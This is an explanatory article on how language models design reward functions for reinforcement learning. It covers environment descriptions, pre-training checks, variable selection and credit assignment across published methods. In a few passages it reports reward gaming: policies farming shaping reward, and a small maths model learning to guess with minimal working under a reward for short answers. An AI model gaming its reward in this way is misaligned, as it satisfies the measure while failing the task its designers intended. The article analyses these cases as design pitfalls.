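# How language models design reward functions: choosing state variables and composing reward terms

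## Reward functions, task scores and the design loop

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and over many attempts adjusts its behaviour to make the total as large as possible. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function. A person usually writes it as a short piece of code, and the agent learns whatever behaviour that code rewards. Since 2023, researchers have also used large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to write reward functions. The model writes the code from a description of the task and revises it using training results. Most of this work concerns simulated robots.

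### States, actions and returns

Suppose a robot arm must pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. At every time step the simulator has a state, including the arm's joint angles, the gripper's position, and the cube's position and speed. The agent receives some or all of this state as its observation and chooses an action, here a set of motor commands. The simulator then computes the next state, and the reward function assigns a number to what happened. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, in practice a neural network whose weights change during training. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a fresh start to the end.

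Training maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less, with the return defined as $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after a hundred steps adds about 0.37 to the return.

It is easy to forget that training works on the sum of rewards over time. Suppose that touching the cube earns a reward of 0.1 per step, while completing a hold earns 5 once and ends the episode. An agent that rests its gripper on the cube for 200 steps collects 20 before discounting, so it has no reason to lift the cube. Experts make this mistake too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 reinforcement learning practitioners design rewards for a small grid puzzle in one-hour sessions. Most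 (83%) set the numbers by asking how good it was to be in each state, and only 30% remarked on how rewards accumulate. Just over half (53%) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in at least some grid layouts.

The simplest reward for the cube is a sparse one, which is 1 when the hold succeeds and 0 otherwise. An untrained arm moves more or less at random and may never hold a cube in the air, so every attempt scores 0 and training can't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. A dense reward also gives credit for progress, such as bringing the gripper closer, making contact, and each centimetre of height. Adding these intermediate rewards is called shaping. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes the tradeoff that sparse rewards are easier to specify accurately but harder to learn from than dense ones. One mathematical form, potential-based shaping,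 leaves the best policy unchanged, but the shaping that people improvise rarely has that guarantee.

### Reward and task score

The designer of the cube arm cares whether it holds the cube, not how much reward it collects. If the trained arm holds the cube in eight of ten test episodes, its task score is 0.8, regardless of its total reward.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) made this distinction precise in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, calling the task score "fitness". They simulated a creature on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The creature gained one point of fitness for each step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not directly add fitness, but the creature could not eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value to every combination of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn under each one for 75,000 steps.

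The obvious reward function, which rewarded only being fed, did very poorly. The best one gave −0.05 when the creature was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1.0 when it was only thirsty and 0.5 when it was neither. It therefore penalised thirst by 0.04 when the creature was hungry, although the fitness measure doesn't include thirst. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had a penalty of this kind, and its size mattered a good deal. Reward functions that gave too much for quenching thirst kept the creature at the water when it should have been eating. In a second experiment, with food hidden in boxes, the best of the 54,000 reward functions searched rewarded opening boxes.

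A good reward function can reward things the designer does not value in themselves, because they help the agent learn in the training time available. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) points out that countless reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour but differ in how quickly an agent learns it.

### The reward design problem

The task of finding the best reward has a standard formula:

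$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. $M$ is the environment: its states, the available actions, and the rule for how each action changes the state. $R$ is a candidate reward function. $\mathcal{A}_M$ is the learning procedure, which uses $R$ to train an agent in $M$ and produces a policy. $F$ returns that policy's task score, such as the cube arm's 0.8. $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, here the average over everything random in training and testing. $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards under consideration, which might be all weightings of six fixed terms or all the Python functions a model could write. $\arg\max$ selects the rewards with the highest average score, and $R^*$ is one of them.

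*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) adds the practical condition that the designer can query $F$ only by submitting a finished policy. *REvolve* (2024) notes that reward design has no differentiable cost function, so gradient-based optimisation does not apply. The designer therefore has to try rewards and see what results.

Testing each candidate reward takes a lot of computation. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), in which researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh compared published methods, limited most searches to 40 candidate rewards. Training with each candidate ran for a million simulated steps, or 20 million on a set of assistive-care tasks. On two humanoid tasks, 93 such searches took about 2,200 hours on high-end graphics processors, or roughly a day of processor time per search.

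The task score is also noisy. Random numbers set the network's starting weights and the agent's early moves, so two training runs under the same reward can produce different scores. Researchers call each run a seed. Ma and colleagues trained five times under each final reward and averaged the results, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* repeated whole searches five or ten times per task. Within a search, however, it trained only one policy per candidate, so a mediocre reward can score highest in a round by luck.

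A reward that is best for one learning algorithm, $\mathcal{A}$ in the formula, may be useless for another. Booth and colleagues tested this on a version of the hungry-and-thirsty grid. One reward earned an average cumulative task score of 232,055 with the algorithm DDQN and 107 with A2C, which had in effect learned nothing. They then ranked 107 expert-written rewards by their results under four algorithms and compared the rankings in pairs. Four of the six pairs showed almost no correlation, and the highest correlation was 0.25, where 1 means identical order. Noise may account for some of the disagreement between rankings, since each score averaged only ten runs. It does not explain the gap between DDQN and A2C, and a significant difference remained when they repeated that comparison with 30 new runs. However, results from a single toy grid are weak evidence about robots.

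This complicates comparisons between rewards. When Ma and colleagues compared model-written rewards with the hand-written ones in their benchmarks, they kept training settings that earlier researchers had tuned for the hand-written rewards. If anything, this put the model-written rewards at a disadvantage.

### The loop

People have long designed reward functions by trial and error, a process jokingly called "graduate student descent". Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function this way. *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) describes the process for a simulated humanoid that should travel far. The practitioner starts by rewarding distance, trains a policy, and finds the humanoid flailing its arms or rolling along the ground. The practitioner then adds a term for energy or for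 an upright torso, adjusts the weights of the terms, and trains again.

Systems built on language models automate the same routine, and nearly all of them fit one five-step loop:

1. Generate. The language model reads a description of the task and of the environment and writes one or more candidate rewards, usually as Python functions. If the benchmark ships with a hand-written reward (the reference reward), the model does not get to see it.
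2. Check. Cheap tests throw out broken candidates before anyone pays for training. Typically the code must parse, run for one simulated step and return finite numbers.
3. Train. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy under each surviving candidate.
4. Evaluate. The search grades each policy, by its task score where it has access to one, and otherwise by the judgement of a person or of a model that looks at images of the policy in action.
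5. Select and revise. The search keeps the best candidate, or a population of good ones, and the language model writes the next batch with those rewards and their results in view.

The third step uses the most resources, and inspecting the code cannot yet replace it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round on a task in which a robot arm must press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, and all eight passed the checks. The resulting policies ranged from one that never succeeded to one that succeeded 89% of the time.

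### Automated search before and after language models

Automated reward search is older than language models. Singh and colleagues enumerated rewards by brute force in 2009. The next year, Niekum used genetic programming instead, and Sorg, Lewis and Singh improved rewards by gradient ascent in agents whose planning method allowed it. By 2018, a team at Google was tuning hand-written reward terms on a large scale under the name AutoRL. Researchers began using language models for this in 2023. In Language to Rewards, by Yu and colleagues, a model set the weights of predefined reward terms, and a planner used the resulting reward to choose actions without training a policy. Later that year, Text2Reward and Eureka dropped the predefined terms and had the model write the whole function.

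Genetic programming scores a population of programs, then makes new ones by altering the better ones at random or by splicing two together. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) applied it to the six-by-six hungry-and-thirsty grid. Given the same two state variables, hunger and thirst, the evolved reward beat the best one from the brute-force search, which could only choose among preset values. Adding the agent's position as two further variables helped slightly. Niekum also mixed in two or four variables that held random numbers, and the search soon learned to ignore them, so a program could pick out relevant state variables for a reward, at least on this small grid.

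AutoRL tunes the weights of a fixed set of reward terms. For a robot that must drive to a goal, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, wrote six terms by hand: a constant for each step, the distance to the goal, collisions, turning speed, clearance from obstacles, and arrival. An optimiser proposed a weight for each term, trained an agent, measured how reliably it reached the goal, and used the results so far to propose the next set of weights. Faust and colleagues extended the method to four standard simulated-body tasks, training up to 1,000 agents per search. On the humanoid, the hardest of the four, tuning the reward beat tuning the learning settings by 489% with one of their two learning algorithms. The method cannot add terms, so if nobody has written one for clearance, the search cannot reward clearance directly.

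Before language models, a designer could either search freely over programs, which required a great many evaluations, or search efficiently within a family of rewards that somebody had to define first. A language model eases this tradeoff because it has been trained on a great deal of code and can write a plausible reward on the first attempt from the task description and variable names. Its revisions are informed guesses about what went wrong, whereas genetic programming makes random edits. *REvolve* keeps the evolutionary algorithm but replaces the handcrafted mutation and crossover operators with a language model.

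Some direct evidence supports the value of free-form code. Ma and colleagues built a template-based baseline modeled on Language to Rewards and, where they could, used the components of the hand-written rewards as its building blocks. It performed about as well as the free-form method on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but much worse on tasks with many joints to control, even when both methods had tried the same number of rewards. Because the baseline was their own adaptation, the size of the gap deserves some caution. The language model only proposes better candidates. Each one that passes the checks still needs a training run, and someone still has to supply $F$.

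A model can write code that computes the reward, or it can serve as the reward itself. Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, call the first kind explicit and the second implicit. In an implicit system, a model might read a text summary of what the agent did and answer whether it matched the instruction, or compare each camera image with a sentence such as "the cube is in the air" and return the similarity as the reward.

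Having a language model write reward code takes far fewer model calls than having a model score every step. The searches in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* needed around 130 model calls each on average, while a typical search ran through at least 40 million simulation steps. A model that scored every step would have to run at each one, which is why implicit systems tend to use small image models, or use a large model's preferences to train a separate scorer that takes less computation. A person can also read reward code and see that it rewards height but omits the two-second hold. However, an image model can respond to anything visible in the picture, while reward code can use only the quantities that the simulator exposes and the language model knows about.

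## What the language model is told about the environment

The prompt describes the environment, including which quantities the language model can use and what they are called. In published systems, this description is source code, a hand-written outline in Python, or ordinary prose.

### Source code, outline or prose

Source code for the cube task might include a function like this invented one:

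```python
def compute_observations(self):
    self.ee_pos = self.body_states[:, self.hand_id, 0:3]
    self.cube_pos = self.root_states[:, 1, 0:3]
    self.cube_vel = self.root_states[:, 1, 7:10]
    lifted = self.cube_pos[:, 2] > self.goal_z
    self.hold_buf = torch.where(lifted, self.hold_buf + 1, 0)
    self.obs_buf = torch.cat((self.dof_pos, self.ee_pos, self.cube_pos), dim=-1)
```

A capable model can work out from these lines that the first three numbers stored for each object are its position and the eighth to tenth are its velocity. `ee` is a common abbreviation for end effector, the gripper at the end of the arm. `hold_buf` is a poor name, but the line that computes it shows that it is a counter that rises while the cube stays above the goal height and returns to zero when the cube drops below it.

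Ma and colleagues chose to give Eureka's language model the environment's source code because it shows what the variables mean and which ones a reward can use, and because it is in the same style as the code the model will write. They first remove the reward, and then a script cuts the file down to the code that computes the agent's observations. This lowers the cost and fits the text into GPT-4's limited context window, but it also leaves out any quantity that the simulator tracks but the observation code doesn't use.

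An outline keeps the names and drops the workings:

```python
class CubeLift:
    cube: RigidObject
    robot: Arm
    goal_height: float        # metres, from the table to the cube's underside
    hold_steps: int           # steps in a row at or above goal_height

class RigidObject:
    position: ndarray[(3,)]   # centre of the object, metres, z points up
    velocity: ndarray[(3,)]   # metres per second

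class Arm:
    gripper_position: ndarray[(3,)]
    def is_grasping(self, obj: RigidObject) -> bool
```

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used this form. It is shorter than a flat list of every attribute and resembles the Python the model will write, but someone who knows the simulator has to prepare it. For this reason, *DrS* (2024), which learns rewards from success signals on training tasks, lists access to the task's source code as one of Text2Reward's assumptions.

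The prose version might read:

> A robot arm stands at a table with a small cube on it. The state includes the gripper's position, the cube's position and speed, and how long the cube has been at the target height. Actions move the arm's joints and open or close the gripper.

A method for the racing game Gran Turismo, which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reimplemented, uses a prose description of the state and actions. Prose is the easiest form to write, but it leaves out exact names and array shapes, so someone must add a glossary before the model can write code that runs.

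A prose description of a task can also be wrong. Ma and colleagues gave the model the official task descriptions from a benchmark with two simulated hands. In the description of DoorCloseOutward, the task is to open a closed door. But the task score, which the model doesn't see, counts success when a distance called `door_handle_dist` is below 0.5. Success on DoorOpenInward requires that distance to be above 0.5, so the DoorCloseOutward score apparently rewards closing the door. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, ran three search methods on DoorCloseOutward, and none averaged more than 42% success. The contradiction may be one reason, although the task is also physically hard.

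There is little evidence that one form of environment description works better than another. Most of the methods in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* give the language model the full source code, but REvolve, the strongest published method overall in that comparison, gives it an outline. A separate test of adding source code to the prompt showed no clear benefit.

### Misread names and missing quantities

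Even complete source code can mislead a language model about which variables a reward function can use. In the humanoid code that Ma and colleagues show, the environment stores its force readings in `self.vec_sensor_tensor` and passes them to a function that receives them as `sensor_force_torques`. The same function extracts the torso's position from a larger array and stores it as `torso_position`, a local variable that no longer exists once the function returns. A reward function that tries to read `torso_position` from the environment will fail, even though the name appears in the prompt. Their prompt allows only attributes of the environment class as inputs, which in this code means names that start with `self.`.

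Other mistakes produce code that runs. GPT-4 wrote one reward for Xie and colleagues for a task almost identical to the cube task, lifting a cube by 0.2 metres. The reward compares the goal height with the height of the cube's centre, which is already two centimetres above the table when the cube is lying on it. The expert-written reward accounts for this by adding half the cube's size to the goal. The height terms in GPT-4's version peak two centimetres below the expert's threshold for success, so an arm that maximised them exactly would stop short. The outline published with the paper describes the variable as the object's 3D position, without mentioning the centre.

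The description should also include units and ranges. In that outline, a comment gives the range of `gripper_openness` as 0 to 1. Without the comment, a model could reasonably interpret 0.05 as five centimetres.

Array shapes cause errors because simulators often run thousands of copies of a task at once. Each copy has its own gripper and cube, but `torch.norm(self.ee_pos - self.cube_pos)` returns a single number for all the copies. Adding `dim=-1` gives the separate distance for each copy that training requires.

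Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 reward functions without an example and 100 with one example from a related task in the prompt. They counted the errors in each set before GPT-4 could repair them.

| Outcome | No example | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Used an attribute that belongs to another class | 6% | 4% |
| Invented an attribute | 3% | 2% |
| Wrong syntax or array shape | 3% | 3% |
| Imported the wrong package | 1% | 1% |
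| Ran without error | 87% | 90% |

In both sets, most failures came from using the wrong name, for instance trying to read `gripper_openness` from the cube. These figures are from 2023, and "ran without error" is a low standard because a reward that measures height from the wrong point would pass.

Sometimes the simulator has no variable for the quantity the reward needs. Without a counter like `hold_steps`, a reward that uses only the current state can't distinguish a cube that has just arrived at the target height from one that has been there for two seconds. A person can add the counter to the simulator, or the reward function can store a value between steps. For example, the expert reward for turning a tap in Xie and colleagues' benchmark saves the last angle and rewards the change. Otherwise the language model has to use a proxy, such as low cube speed.

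### Listing the variables first

MLREF, which builds rewards from a pool of reusable terms, has the language model list the usable variables before it writes any reward. Liu and colleagues call this step environment reflection. The model receives the environment code and must list as many relevant state variables as possible, with their types, uses and tensor shapes. It may list only names that begin with `self.`, and it is told that a function's inputs may be aliases that reward code cannot reach, the `sensor_force_torques` problem. It must not write reward code at this stage.

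The list's entry for the cube might give `self.cube_pos`, a float tensor of shape (number of copies, 3) that holds the cube's position. The model next writes a specification for each reward term, with its name, purpose, input variables and their types. It then writes the code, whose inputs must match the specification. The list is a reference for both steps and a check against undefined variables.

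It is unclear how much the list contributes. When Liu and colleagues removed all reflection from MLREF, results on three tasks fell to an average of 53% of the full system's, but this also removed the analysis of the task and of every training round. One weakness of the list is that the same model writes it from the same code, so if the model mistakes the cube's centre for its underside, the list carries that mistake into every later step.

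### Checks before training

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* put the candidates from every method through the same four tests:

1. The code must parse as Python.
2. It must define a function with the expected signature, meaning the agreed name and inputs, and must not use forbidden symbols.
3. It must run for one step in the environment.
4. It must return finite numbers in the right shape, all within 60 seconds.

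Most invented variables fail at the third test, and the missing `dim=-1` fails at the fourth. In that comparison, RF-Agent gave the model eight attempts to repair the code and CARD gave it ten, while Eureka and REvolve allowed none. Xie and colleagues kept sending error messages back to GPT-4 until the code ran, which cut the error rate from about 10% to nearly zero.

Ma and colleagues instead sampled 16 rewards at a time, and in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran. If each reward fails independently with probability $p$, all 16 fail with probability $p^{16}$, which is about 1 in 65,000 at $p = 0.5$ and only 19% even at $p = 0.9$. Their finding therefore shows that the search could get started, but individual rewards may still have failed often.

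A single test step can miss errors. At the start of an episode the arm isn't holding the cube, so Python doesn't run the lines under `if is_grasped:`, and an invented variable there can go unnoticed until training has started. Eureka compiles its rewards first, which should expose such errors earlier. A test step can also miss the problem in a reward that takes the logarithm of the distance to the cube, because the result is finite until the distance reaches zero. Expert code in Xie and colleagues' benchmark adds 0.00001 to the distance to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

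One can also test whether a reward makes sense. During development, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* required each reward to score a scripted expert higher than a random policy. The test rejected none of roughly 600 candidates and was dropped. The rewards may all have been reasonable, but the test is also easy to pass.

### Text2Reward's examples and human feedback

Besides the outline, the Text2Reward prompt includes general advice on rewards for handling objects: reward closeness to the object and progress towards its goal state, penalise large movements, and consider giving the reward in stages. It also lists helper functions, such as those for computing distances and rotations.

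In 2023 this was enough for GPT-4 to match or beat the expert-written rewards on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, according to Xie and colleagues, who had tuned the training settings for the expert rewards. A version of the Language to Rewards prompt worked on only two of the tasks in ManiSkill2, one of their two manipulation benchmarks. That prompt treats each object as a single point, which doesn't work for pushing a chair, while the Text2Reward outline includes a function that returns points across the chair's surface. Two of the trained policies, for picking and stacking cubes, also worked on a real arm once a camera system estimated the cubes' positions.

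In some runs, the prompt also included an example instruction and its reward function, drawn from a pool of verified ones. The system chose the example whose instruction was most similar to the current task's, excluding the expert reward for that task. The examples usually helped, especially by showing GPT-4 how to reward progress in stages, but they seem to have hurt on the tap task. With an example, GPT-4 wrote a function that rewarded turning the handle only while the arm gripped it, although pushing from one side also works. Without an example, GPT-4 left out that condition and training went better.

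The printed code suggests that GPT-4 copied a good deal. When given an example, it wrote a reward for moving a cube to a goal that gives 2.25 for success and 0.25 for a grasp, the same values as in the expert's reward for lifting a cube. Its reward for lifting a cube gives 5 and 1, the same values as in the expert's reward for moving one. A simpler explanation for the unfamiliar weights in the first case is that the search had retrieved the lifting task as the example, though Xie and colleagues took them as a sign that language models can tune weights. The results with examples are therefore better evidence of how well GPT-4 adapts expert rewards than of how well it designs new ones.

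Text2Reward also accepts free-text feedback. A person watches a video of the trained policy and describes what went wrong, without seeing the code. In one task, the robot had to stack one cube on another and let go, but the first policy stacked the cube and kept hold of it. The person said the robot should release the cube, and GPT-4 added a bonus for an open grasp. The next policy succeeded only some of the time, so the person asked for a denser reward. GPT-4 then used `gripper_openness` for the first time, apparently because the feedback gave it a reason to, although the property is in the published outline.

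Two rounds of feedback raised the success rate on this task from zero to nearly 100% when the first reward came from a prompt with an example. Weaker starting rewards improved less. The experiment used only three starting rewards for each kind of prompt, and the researchers gave the feedback themselves.

### When the environment is text

A reward function can also take text as input. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had the language model Kimi K2 write reward functions for training a much smaller model, a three-billion-parameter version of Llama. The task was to solve school maths problems from the public GSM8K dataset. Each reward function receives the prompts, the completions (what the smaller model wrote) and the correct answers.

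With so few inputs, a model is unlikely to invent one. But none of them directly measures good reasoning, so Kimi K2 had to search the text to construct its own variables, such as the number of lines of working or whether the text contained a calculation. Its prompt contained 20 sample problems with answers and one example function. Automatic checks blocked most imports, ran the code in a restricted setting, and confirmed that a trial call returned one number per completion.

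The search produced 50 rewards in five rounds. The smaller model trained on each one for 500 steps, alongside three fixed rewards for correct answers and formatting. The fixed rewards alone gave 43.8% accuracy on the test questions, the best single addition gave 64.9%, and the best set of five gave 66.0%. The best single addition counts lines of working and gives the maximum score for three or more. Ahmadi and colleagues checked whether the model was padding its answers, and found that correct answers had more lines than incorrect ones (6.5 on average, against 5.5) and a larger share of lines with arithmetic.

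Three rewards ruined training, and one of them misused an input, the correct answer. To discourage copying, it subtracted a point whenever that answer appeared in the working. But the smaller model isn't given the correct answer, so the answer tends to appear when the model has solved the problem. Accuracy fell to 5.5%. Another reward gave a large bonus for correct answers with at most 30 words of working. The model learned to guess with almost no working, and accuracy fell to 3.0%.

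The gains are probably smaller than they look, because Ahmadi and colleagues ranked the candidates on the same 1,319 test questions they used for the final results. This favours rewards that happened to do well on those questions. Their ranking measure, F1, was meant to balance correctness against formatting. But every question counts as right, wrong or unanswered, so F1 equals $2a/(1+a)$, where $a$ is the accuracy, and gives the same ranking as accuracy.

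Formatting also accounts for part of the improvement. Accepting answers outside the required tags raised the score for a set of three added rewards from 58.5% to 67.7%, and the score for the best set of five to 67.3%. The paper gives no such figure for the fixed rewards alone, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 43.8% reflects better reasoning.

### Contamination

The model may also have information about the environment from its training data. Most of these benchmarks are public, often with their hand-written rewards, so a model may have learned the reference reward in training even when the prompt withholds it. Researchers call this problem contamination.

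Ma and colleagues argued that GPT-4 was unlikely to have produced their results by recalling human-written rewards from its training data. Their two benchmarks came out around or after September 2021, when that data ended, and most of the rewards GPT-4 wrote correlated only weakly with the human ones. The dates partly support the argument, but several of the tasks are older than the benchmarks. For example, Gym, which dates from 2016, already included a running ant task with a written reward. The argument also doesn't cover the Meta-World tasks in Text2Reward, which used the same version of GPT-4, because Meta-World appeared in 2019.

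For newer models, the dates no longer help rule out leakage. Liu and colleagues tested a 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on tasks from the two benchmarks that Ma and colleagues had used. By then the benchmarks and the rewards that Eureka found had been public for years. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists possible leakage among its limitations.

That comparison also measured how far the generated rewards were from the reference rewards, using EPIC, a distance that ignores potential-based shaping and is 0 when two rewards lead to the same best policies. On ten Meta-World tasks, the rewards from three of the four methods tested were about 0.2 from the reference, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. The language model's memory of the reference rewards could explain this, but so could the fact that any sensible reward for these tasks increases as the object moves towards its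 goal. Distance from the reference also had almost no correlation with the task score, so recalling the reference more exactly would not obviously have helped.

Tasks with no published reward give better evidence. Xie and colleagues asked for six behaviours for which they had no expert reward, including a backflip and waving one leg, using two simple simulated bodies. GPT-4 wrote the rewards without an example in the prompt, and the researchers judged from video that policies trained on them succeeded in 94% to 100% of attempts. Ma and colleagues used Eureka to train a simulated hand to spin a pen, a task they devised themselves.

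## How the model chooses state variables for the reward

A simulator can expose far more state variables than any one reward needs, and the choice among them limits what the reward can do. In most systems, the language model picks the variables as it writes the reward code rather than in a separate step.

### Implicit selection

The inputs of a finished reward function show which state variables the model chose. Ma and colleagues give a reward function that GPT-4 wrote for a simulated hand turning an object to a target orientation. Its inputs are the object's orientation, position and angular velocity, the target orientation, and the positions of the fingertips. GPT-4 had the environment code and some general tips on reward design, but no advice on which variables to use. It added angular velocity when it revised the reward to include a penalty on it. The other revisions changed a constant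 in the rotation term and the formula of the distance term, without adding variables.

Each round of Eureka starts from the best reward of the previous round. The prompt includes that reward's code and a summary of its training, but leaves out the other 15 rewards. If the best reward uses gripper position and cube position, all 16 new rewards start as edits of code that uses those two variables. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (Heng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes the model repeat itself, especially when the best reward is mediocre. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also criticizes such searches for keeping little of their history, and adds that greedy selection tends to settle too early on a reward that small edits can't improve.

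The evidence for this is indirect. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports diminishing returns from later rounds and suggests that by then the model mainly tunes coefficients, without making large changes to the structure. It also tracks the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the reference reward. On ten Meta-World tasks, the average distance rose by at most 0.06 over five rounds for each of the four methods tested. That is a small change, but two rewards can be equally far from the reference and use different variables. Counting the variables in each round's rewards would settle the question more directly.

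Repetition matters most when the first winner lacks a variable that the task needs, since no adjustment of weights will supply it.

### The reward observation space

Heng and colleagues made choosing state variables a separate step. They describe each reward by its reward observation space, which consists of the state variables the reward uses and the operations it applies to them. For a simple cube reward, the variables might be gripper position, cube position and goal height. The operations might compute the distance from gripper to cube, convert it into a score that rises as the distance shrinks, and add the cube's height as a fraction of the goal height.

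Two rewards can share all their variables and still teach different behaviour. The angular velocity penalty in the reward that Ma and colleagues print is a good example. For an angular velocity $\omega$ above 0.5, the penalty is

$$e^{-5(\omega - 0.5)}$$

and below 0.5 it is zero. The reward subtracts 0.2 times this amount. Just above the threshold the penalty is close to 1, but at $\omega = 1.5$ it has shrunk to about 0.007. The function therefore penalises slow turning and barely touches fast spinning, which is presumably the opposite of what GPT-4 intended. Angular velocity was a sensible variable to read, but the operation was wrong. A search that blamed the variable for the result would learn the wrong lesson.

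### Alternating between variables and operations

Like Eureka, the method runs for five rounds of 16 rewards each. In odd-numbered rounds, the prompt encourages GPT-4 to choose variables that the last winner did not use. In even-numbered rounds, if the winner's success rate has reached a threshold, GPT-4 keeps the winner's variables and writes new terms from them. Otherwise, it looks for different variables, as in odd-numbered rounds.

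The model chooses variables in rounds 1, 3 and 5 and reworks operations in rounds 2 and 4 if the search always clears the threshold, but changes variables every round if it never does. In Heng and colleagues' block-grasping example, every reward in round 2 uses the same variables as the winning reward from round 1. The rewards in round 3 use different variables but similar operations.

GPT-4 also sees less of the old code when it is choosing variables. The prompt keeps only the first and last logical lines of the winning reward. For the cube, that would leave something like this invented fragment:

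```python
def compute_reward(ee_pos, cube_pos, goal_z):
    return reach + lift, {"reach": reach, "lift": lift}
```

GPT-4 gets the winning reward function's variables and term names but not its formulas, so it can't copy them. Heng and colleagues cite a blog post titled "LLMs don't understand negation" here, apparently reasoning that hiding the code works better than showing it and asking the model not to repeat it.

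The main argument for alternating is that fewer things change at once. When all 16 rewards in a round use the same variables, differences in their scores come from the operations or from luck in training. Differences are harder to explain in the other rounds, because a new variable usually needs new operations too.

Heng and colleagues set each task's threshold to the average success rate of 16 working rewards that GPT-4 writes at the start, so harder tasks get lower thresholds.

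### The state execution table

Alternation alone would not stop GPT-4 from returning to variables it had already tried two rounds earlier. The search therefore keeps a state execution table, with one row for every state variable in the environment. One column counts how many rewards have used the variable. The search also divides each reward's success rate equally among the variables it used, and a second column adds up each variable's shares. The table excludes rewards whose code fails to run.

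The table goes into every later prompt, and GPT-4 is supposed to favour variables with a high share of success and few uses. The table's length depends on the number of variables, so it takes up the same space after 80 rewards as after 16. Resending the code of every past reward would soon have filled the context window of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 that Heng and colleagues used.

In the cube task, for example, Reward 1 uses gripper position, cube position and cube height. Its policy succeeds 60% of the time, so each variable receives 0.60 / 3 = 0.20. Reward 2 uses gripper position and joint velocity. Its policy succeeds 10% of the time, so each variable receives 0.10 / 2 = 0.05.

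| State variable | Times used | Share of success |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper position | 2 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 |
| Cube position | 1 | 0.20 |
| Cube height | 1 | 0.20 |
| Joint velocity | 1 | 0.05 |
| Hold counter | 0 | 0 |

The table shows that no reward has used the hold counter yet, which a prompt containing only Reward 1 would not show. But the prompt's two preferences conflict for the hold counter, because it has both the fewest uses and the lowest share. GPT-4 has to weigh one against the other by its own judgement.

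### The problem of crediting single variables

Gripper position now leads the table because it appeared in both rewards, but there is no evidence that it caused any of the success. The two training runs are not enough to tell whether Reward 1 would have done worse, equally well or even better without it.

Equal division also makes a variable's share depend on how many other variables the reward uses. If Reward 1 had used six variables and still succeeded 60% of the time, cube height would have received 0.10 instead of 0.20 for the same contribution. A variable's total also grows with the number of rewards that use it. A variable that appears in 20 two-variable rewards, each with a 5% success rate, gets 20 × 0.025 = 0.50, twice the highest total in the table above. Dividing each total by the number of uses would help with this second problem. Gripper position would drop to 0.125, below cube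 position and cube height at 0.20. GPT-4 can do that division from the two columns, but it still could not identify which variable in Reward 1 made it succeed.

The designer could remove one variable at a time and train again under Reward 1, first without gripper position, then without cube position, then without cube height. Each run would measure how far success falls without that variable. A large fall would be evidence that the variable matters in that reward.

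Testing a state variable by removing it from the reward is difficult, partly because one reward term can use several variables. The distance from gripper to cube needs both positions, so removing gripper position deletes the whole reaching term, which also used cube position. Some variables also duplicate each other. Cube height is the vertical coordinate of cube position, so a reward without the separate height input could still get it from the position. Removing either one might change little, which would make both look useless. The designer would have to test variables together as well as separately, and the number of subsets doubles with each extra variable, from 8 for three variables to 1,024 for ten.

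Noise increases the number of training runs needed to test a variable. Suppose the success rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point fall at two standard errors then takes eight runs with the variable and eight without it. Testing the three variables in Reward 1 would need 32 runs, eight for the full reward and eight for each version with one variable removed. That is nearly as many as *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses for a whole search. The state execution table needs no extra runs because it uses those the search already does, but they were not designed to isolate a variable.

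Liu and colleagues assign credit to each whole reward term based on how closely it tracks performance during training. This is more fine-grained than dividing credit equally among the terms, but it still relies on correlation.

### Reconciling the description with the success test

Choosing good variables also depends on how GPT-4 interprets the task. In the earlier DoorCloseOutward example, the benchmark's description gives an open door as the goal, but its success test apparently rewards a closed one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also reports inaccurate task descriptions. In such cases, GPT-4 may pick the right variable but reward changing it in the wrong direction.

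Heng and colleagues try to catch such conflicts before the search starts. They give GPT-4 the user's description, the expert's success code and the environment code, and it rewrites the description to a fixed template. The template covers the robots and objects present, the goal state of each object, the starting conditions, and what might happen after the goal. GPT-4 then writes the rewards in a separate conversation that includes the new description but not the original one or the success code.

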